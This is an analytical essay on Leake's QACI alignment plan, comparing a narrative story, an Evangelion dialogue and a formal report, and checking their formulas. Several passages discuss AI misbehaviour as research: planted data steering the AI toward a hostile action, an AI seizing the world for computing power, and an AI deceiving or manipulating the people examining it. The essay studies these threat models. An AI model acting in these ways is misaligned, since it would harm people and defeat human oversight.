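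Misato asks why they don't try to escape. Ritsuko says that fictional people should work out who is writing them and why, then try to have a good effect on the outside world, which is probably more real than theirs. Their author seems to want to explain alignment, so they should keep explaining it. Similarly, an imagined QACI user should keep working on the question, because the answer matters in the real world. Ritsuko is confident that some people understand this well enough to do it, and says she could do it herself. Rei erases everyone's memory of the conversation.

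The scene is a good joke, and the advice seems right. But Ritsuko gives no evidence for her claim about how a person would react, and the engineers couldn't fully test it in a rehearsal, because a volunteer would know they were real rather than simulated.

A commenter on the narrative explanation also asked what happens to the virtual Cindys afterwards. If the AI makes its guesses by simulating people in detail, it may create and delete many of them. Leake agreed that the AI could save them, or recompute them later, to live in the resulting utopia. Leake added that if the user were Leake, those local deaths would probably be acceptable for a better chance of saving the world, though another user might not accept them.

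The plan also gives one person enormous power. In another discussion of QACI, a commenter said they wouldn't be comfortable even with an AI maximising their own extrapolated values, because a person with control over the universe may come to want things they wouldn't want in a normal society. The commenter would prefer to design a social process that most people could trust, then point the AI at that.

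Leake has answered that a user who worries about corruption can use the process to design a better process, one more likely to preserve or recover the values they had just before the launch. The user can also defer to other people. This works for someone who notices the danger early, but a user who is already corrupt has little reason to try. The weekly reset may be a better protection, because no copy holds power for more than a week and corruption can carry over only through the notes.

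### Averaging over the places the formula might look

Loc returns many possible locations for the question, and each can lead to a different scoring function. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. Suppose the correct location leads to a function that scores action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.2, while a wrong one scores them 0.1 and 0.6. If the correct location has a weight of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, then

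A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

B: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36

The AI chooses A, as it should. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 instead, B wins by 0.52 to 0.26. With these scores, the correct location needs a little over 0.41 of the weight for A to win.

Leake has stressed that the averaging comes before the choice of action. Suppose two slightly different locations both correspond to the right user and have a weight of 0.3 each, while the wrong one has 0.4. An AI that first picked the most likely location would use the wrong one and choose B, even though the average over all three still favours A.

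In part 15, Misato changes the formula in a way that makes finding the right question more important. She thinks a location shouldn't lose weight just because its answer is hard to find, since users may need to do very complicated things. So for each location of the question, the formula now rescales the masses of the answers to add up to 1. This also helps the wrong locations. If the answers have a total mass of one in a thousand at the right location and one in a trillion at a wrong one, both totals become 1. Misato hopes the search for the question will already have excluded the bad cases.

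When Shinji asks what happens if the location is wrong, Ritsuko distinguishes naive mislocations from adversarial ones. A naive mislocation is an accident, such as a "Boltzmann blob", a string that happens to match in some random part of the universe. Ritsuko hopes the correct signal will outweigh the noise. If accidental locations had 0.8 of the weight but their scores averaged 0.5 for every action, they would add 0.4 to both A and B, and A would still score higher, 0.58 to 0.44.

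Accidents might not favour all actions equally. The functions that are easiest to find are simple, and many of them could happen to favour the same actions. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake worries that details of how programs are encoded could dominate the result. One suggestion there is to have the user choose between pairs of actions, in the hope that the added symmetry cancels out some of the noise.

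In an adversarial mislocation, an alien superintelligence or an AI from Earth plants data for the formula to find. The sketch limits the size of scores so that a bad location can't win with one enormous score, and the dialogue keeps every score between 0 and 1. An attacker can still gain by giving extreme scores. Suppose a cautious user gives the best action a score of 0.6 and a hostile action, C, a score of 0, while a planted function gives C a score of 1 and everything else 0. If the correct location has a weight of 0.6 and the planted one has 0.4, C wins by 0.40 to 0.36. Ritsuko's list of open problems includes possible remedies, such as giving extreme scores less weight or giving each function a fixed budget of votes to divide among the actions.

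Ritsuko first hopes that the imagined users will come up with a decision theory that deals with attackers. Misato then remembers Rose, a recently published rule for bargaining between utility functions that is supposed to resist threats, and Ritsuko applies it to the whole calculation. An attacker might plant a utility function that punishes what the human wants, purely to extract a concession, and a threat-resistant rule should keep the attacker from gaining by this. Leake and Persson list Rose only as a possible alternative to plain averaging. Neither post works through an example with it. Even if Rose does resist threats, it can't identify which function came from the human, so a heavily weighted planted function would still have a lot of influence.

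Ritsuko also wants a physicist to consider whether many-worlds lets alien superintelligences forge any blob. An alien AI that generates random gigabytes would match our blob in only a tiny fraction of its branches. But if our blob also comes from quantum noise, we generate it in only a tiny fraction of our branches, so its improbability may not give us an advantage. The observation blobs should help, since the aliens would have to reproduce our Wikipedia as well.

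### A single action

The AI tries to maximise the combined function, which gives each action a score between 0 and 1, whereas the utility function in Cindy's story rates outcomes. Leake and Persson saw no benefit in asking for a utility function and didn't think it would make the AI's guesses easier. A user who has a utility function can still turn it into action scores by defining what each action would lead to. This requires a theory of how the AI's output affects the world that contains it, but the users have as many weeks as they want to develop that theory.

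In part 4, Ritsuko makes the scoring program deterministic and has it ignore all input, so the correct scores are fixed, like the digits of pi, and the AI can't change them. But an AI that cares only about this calculation has no reason to care about people. Ritsuko wants the strong box around it because, she says, it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power if it could, and might drop an anvil on its own head along the way.

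She also wants the AI to be one-shot, meaning that it returns one action, such as a Linux command, and halts. Misato asks whether a single action can be enough. Ritsuko expects the first AI, AI₀, to use that action to build and launch a better one, AI₁, which can observe the world and improve itself. In a separate exchange, Leake argued that AI₀ needs no feedback from the world because it can design a very robust successor before it acts. Leake expected this successor to keep itself aligned and have enough error correction to avoid corruption almost indefinitely.

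This makes the first AI simpler to specify, but it has to be extremely capable. The commenter who thought it would need to be strongly superintelligent wanted an alignment plan to have a "capabilities dial", which people could turn up just far enough to save the world. On this view, a slightly superhuman AI should use biotechnology or computer security to end the immediate danger, and leave the remaining problems for later. QACI instead requires AI₀ to solve embedded agency and stable self-improvement first. Because the design is one-shot, people also can't start with a small action and see how it turns out.

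In the comments on the narrative explanation, someone asked why AI₁ would be careful while still working out what the user wanted. Leake replied that AI₁ could guess early on that the user would strongly dislike it causing damage. This is a plausible guess for an AI that already understands people, but it leaves open how much damage the AI would accept in exchange for better information. Another commenter worried instead that an AI so uncertain about its goal might do nothing forever.

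In *All of Jobst Heitzig's Comments + Replies*, Heitzig asks whether the one-shot AI has to maximise anything. It could be a satisficer, which would try to save the world with a decent probability and not push for more. Heitzig suspects that people might misspecify the target, and that a maximiser would then save the world in some "optimal" way that nobody foresaw or likes. He also asks whether switching to satisficing now, to buy time for Leake's plan, would hinder it.

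The imagined users could approximate satisficing by giving every acceptable action a score of 1, but the AI would still maximise the probability that its action is acceptable. A real satisficer would need a different solver, perhaps one that stops at the first action with an estimated score above 0.9. Such a solver would be less likely to choose an action whose score it had badly overestimated, but it might accept one that launches a maximiser, unless the scoring function rules that out.

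## Did the dialogue explain the plan better than Leake's other writeups?

The dialogue explains why the mathematics has the parts it does better than Leake's other two texts. The story about Cindy is a better introduction, and the formal report is a better place to look up a formula. Nobody has tested how well readers understood any of the three, so this judgement rests on the texts and the comments underneath.

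### Three orders of explanation

Leake wrote the narrative explanation, according to its first line, because "a bunch of people" were having a hard time understanding QACI. It follows events in order, from Cindy's webcam to the long chain of simulated Cindys, and needs no mathematics. Leake warned that it was only one example of how the plan could go, and was meant more to show what QACI aims for than to justify the plan. The story is also slightly out of date, because Cindy's answer rates outcomes and the plan now scores actions.

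The formal report takes the opposite approach. It goes through nine groups of definitions, from sets to Kolmogorov simplicity, and then two sections of physics before it gets to "the core mechanisms of QACI". It explains its symbols but assumes the reader knows basic set notation.

Leake and Persson send newcomers to the narrative explanation first. They suggest the dialogue to anyone who would rather see the mathematics built up gradually, with more context. For Loc, the hardest definition, they refer readers back to the dialogue, citing part 7 as "a gentler introduction".

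Most definitions in the dialogue address a problem that a character has just noticed. But the order is less top-down than Ritsuko promises. She doesn't reach what she calls the core of her idea, the imagined question and answer, until part 9, after two parts of formulas about finding and replacing blobs. Shinji opens part 9 by asking what they are supposed to do with all this. By then, readers who haven't read about Cindy have had only a few hints of the core idea, so they should follow Leake and Persson's advice and read about her first.

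| What a reader wants to know | Narrative explanation | Dialogue | Formal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What QACI stands for | First sentence | Part 9 | Not given |
| How to replace a blob | No formula | Parts 7 to 14 | Section 3.3 |
| Why answers carry a signature | No signatures | Part 10 | Not given |
| How one imagined user calls the next | Told as a story | Part 11 | Only implied |

The last row shows a serious gap in the report. The report's formula gives the human's mathematics six values, which Leake and Persson describe only as things it "might need access to". In the dialogue, Misato asks where an imagined user would get the values needed to call QACI again, and Ritsuko changes the formula to supply them. The report has no such exchange, so it is hard to tell from it that the user can pass the work on to further copies.

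### The signature as a test case

The report introduces the hash behind the signature in section 1.7, before mentioning a human or an answer. One requirement there refers to search programs that "will be defined later". Two later sections attach the signature to answers and search for it, but the report doesn't explain what would go wrong without it. The reader who saw no purpose for signatures cited them as an example of a wider problem, and it seems fair to say, as that reader did, that the post had a lot of math but little explanation of its aim.

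In the dialogue, the reader sees the formula fail first, and the signature is Ritsuko's repair.

However, Ritsuko only suggests "a long cryptographic hash", and an ordinary one would not prevent forgery. Leake and Persson require a hash that people can compute but the AI cannot, whatever trick it uses. They suggest using one that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers. The hash must also take longer to compute than an honest search program has time to run. The dialogue explains why there is a signature, but readers need the report to learn why the hash must take so long to compute. The dialogue mentions this requirement only in its closing list of open problems, which refers readers to the report.

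The narrative explanation doesn't include signatures, but the idea came up in its comments when a reader doubted that random personal data would stop aliens from faking the whole scene. Leake wasn't confident either, and suggested tying the answer to a randomly generated signature key. The same reader had raised the truck accident that Shinji asks about in part 11, and the launch of a hostile AI during the interval, which is the last item on Ritsuko's list. Leake had hoped to collect objections to the narrative explanation and answer them in a new post, and the dialogue partly does this.

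### What readers made of it

The formal report, published on 10 June 2023, had 48 points and 7 comments on LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page in September 2026. Orthogonal's launch announcement had 217 points and 4 comments. The site estimates a reading time of one minute for the announcement and thirteen for the report. Points measure approval, and readers can easily approve of a new organisation without following its mathematics, so these figures are very weak evidence of how well either post explains the plan.

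*an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* drew more than a dozen comments, mostly about the survivorship argument in part 1 and realityfluid in part 5. Nobody asked about the programs f and g or about Loc. It seems more likely that few people worked through the formulas than that the explanation was so clear no one had questions, since two of the formulas contain errors that no commenter mentioned.

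The few people who commented on the report engaged more with its definitions. One proposed a different way to define a distribution. Another asked whether SimilarPasts, the measure of how much history two worlds share, works like a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Leake said it was something like that, applied to distributions over world-states. This may only be because people who like definitions are more likely to read a formal report.

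The reader who asked about unlimited computing power did get lost in the dialogue. When Leake asked how far they had got, they replied with a longer list of doubts, including how anyone could get an oracle from "Turing jumps" in practice.

That last doubt points to a weakness in the writing. In part 5, Misato proposes giving the program that runs every universe a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, but Ritsuko decides against it. A few parts later, Ritsuko gives the imagined user a mathematical oracle for a different purpose. The reader seems to have confused the two and thought the rejected idea was part of the plan. A plain exposition could have left out the halting oracle.

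The narrative explanation caused a different misunderstanding, that Cindy's gigabyte is training data from which the AI learns about her. Leake twice had to explain in the comments that it works more like coordinates, which the AI uses to pick out the human in the world. The dialogue is much clearer on this point, because Ritsuko calls the blob an anchor and explains over two parts how to find it.

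There is slight evidence that some readers wanted smaller steps. One person made Anki flashcards for the report and said that someone had found them easier to understand than the post. This is a second-hand account of a single reader, but it fits Leake and Persson's warning that the report presents everything at once.

Talking to Leake may have explained the plan better than any of the texts. A commenter on the narrative explanation later said that long conversations with Leake had mostly convinced them the plan was workable. Shinji says something similar in part 17, that one can figure out the math, especially if one can question its inventor in real time. Unlike the reader, he can do that. Ritsuko knows of at least one other person who tried to learn the math and came to understand it somewhat well.

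The plan remained easy to misread. In an exchange from 2024 or earlier, Leake told someone there were "a bunch of things wrong" with their summary of QACI. In the summary, the AI settled on its single best model of the human before choosing an action. Leake's correction starts with a competent, honourable human who receives a rock engraved with a one-gigabyte secret key and can write a gigabyte in reply. This is a good short version of the plan because readers are unlikely to confuse a physical object like a rock with training data.

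### Jokes, detours and wrong formulas

The dialogue assumes a lot of familiarity with LessWrong. Asuka leaves the room muttering about "eiffel towers in rome and waluigi hyperstition", a joke readers don't need to get to follow the dialogue. The first half refers to an experiment in which researchers edited a language model's record of where the Eiffel Tower is, and the second to a forum theory about chatbots that flip into the opposite of their intended character.

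The detours are a bigger problem. Part 5 moves from the weights on possible worlds to real numbers and then to halting oracles, which Misato brings up before asking whether they really need to cover this. Part 12, in which the characters learn they are fictional, is also a detour, but it makes a point about the imagined user.

Because the characters improve their formulas as they go, the dialogue contains many that it later abandons. A full definition of Loc appears eight times. This helps on a first read, since each version shows what the new term is for, but someone who comes back to check the definition has to know that the version in part 14 is final. The overall scoring formula is more misleading, because the last version on the page is Shinji's suggestion about the location prior, which Ritsuko rejects in the next line, so a reader who skips to the end will find the wrong formula.

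There are also two apparent mistakes. In part 13, Ritsuko writes the score of an action a as

Score(a) = M[QACI₀(α, γ_q)(a)]

Here QACI₀ is the top-level call, α is the start of the universe and γ_q is a location for the question. The call returns a distribution over scoring functions, so it has a mass for each scoring function and no value at all for an action. She presumably meant

Score(a) = M[u(a)], with u drawn from QACI₀(α, γ_q)

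This is the same kind of weighted average as in the earlier comparison of actions A and B. In part 14 she replaces a with u throughout. The formula then makes sense, but it defines a distribution over scoring functions, and the AI needs a single one. In part 15 she wraps the formula in Rose, the bargaining rule, which turns the distribution into one function. Leake and Persson avoid the problem with a separate step called Compose.

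The other mistake, in part 16, would break the plan if anyone used the formula as written. Ritsuko wants the question blob to lie between the two observations, μ₁ and μ₂, but her formula searches for the question after μ₂ and also requires μ₂ to come after the question. The real question fails the first condition, and a later copy should fail the second, so almost nothing could pass both. The previous version of the formula starts the search after μ₁, as the formal report does, so the change looks like a slip. The report is the better source for anyone who wants to work with the mathematics.

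### What happened to QACI

No published work appears to build on the dialogue itself. The companion report refers readers to it, and a few people have discussed the plan or tried to adapt it. One suggested describing QACI in English and searching for the matching concept, possibly inside a trained AI. Leake replied that the whole point was a fully formal definition. Reading the concept out of an AI would also require pausing the AI after it had thought long enough to represent QACI but before it could deceive or manipulate the people examining it.

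Leake moved on to planning QACI 2, which would have identified the user as whatever is interacting with the AI's computer, without using a blob as a beacon. This would have simplified much of the mathematics that the dialogue teaches. In a set of comments that runs to 2024, Leake later wrote that another proposal, ESP (probably named after Leake's post *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*), had superseded QACI 2. In the same comments, Leake still counted QACI among Orthogonal's notable attempts at a formal goal, and said that people had barely tried to formalise such goals by hand.

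There is little evidence from 2026 on whether Orthogonal was still working on QACI. In March, Orthogonal still called QACI its "foremost agenda for the moment" on its donation page, but that wording comes from the 2023 announcement and may just be out of date. Leake's profile that month still listed the role of head of research at Orthogonal. An April 2026 list of Leake's posts includes the formal report but no later post on QACI. The index of Orthogonal's QACI posts, which Leake promised to keep up to date, doesn't show whether the work continued either.

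Most likely, QACI has been dormant since about 2024, while Leake's interest in formal goals continued. The project expected significant progress within months to years, but has published little about QACI since its first summer. The lack of new posts doesn't prove that the work stopped, because Leake said in *Orthogonal*, the 2023 announcement, that the organisation would be careful about publishing anything that might help people build dangerous AI, and called unlisted posts "a reasonable default".

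Some of Leake's stated views also differ from Ritsuko's. Ritsuko would not update at all on people still being alive. In an undated comment, Leake agrees that this is wrong and says one should update, but by less than if people could survive to watch an AI take over. In the earlier example of two hypotheses about lethal agents, that would put the probability of the first between 9% and 50%. Leake is also more cautious about the mathematical oracle, which Misato simply calls "nifty". Elsewhere, Leake suggests that the imagined researchers could avoid large computations altogether, or wait until they have proofs that running them is safe.
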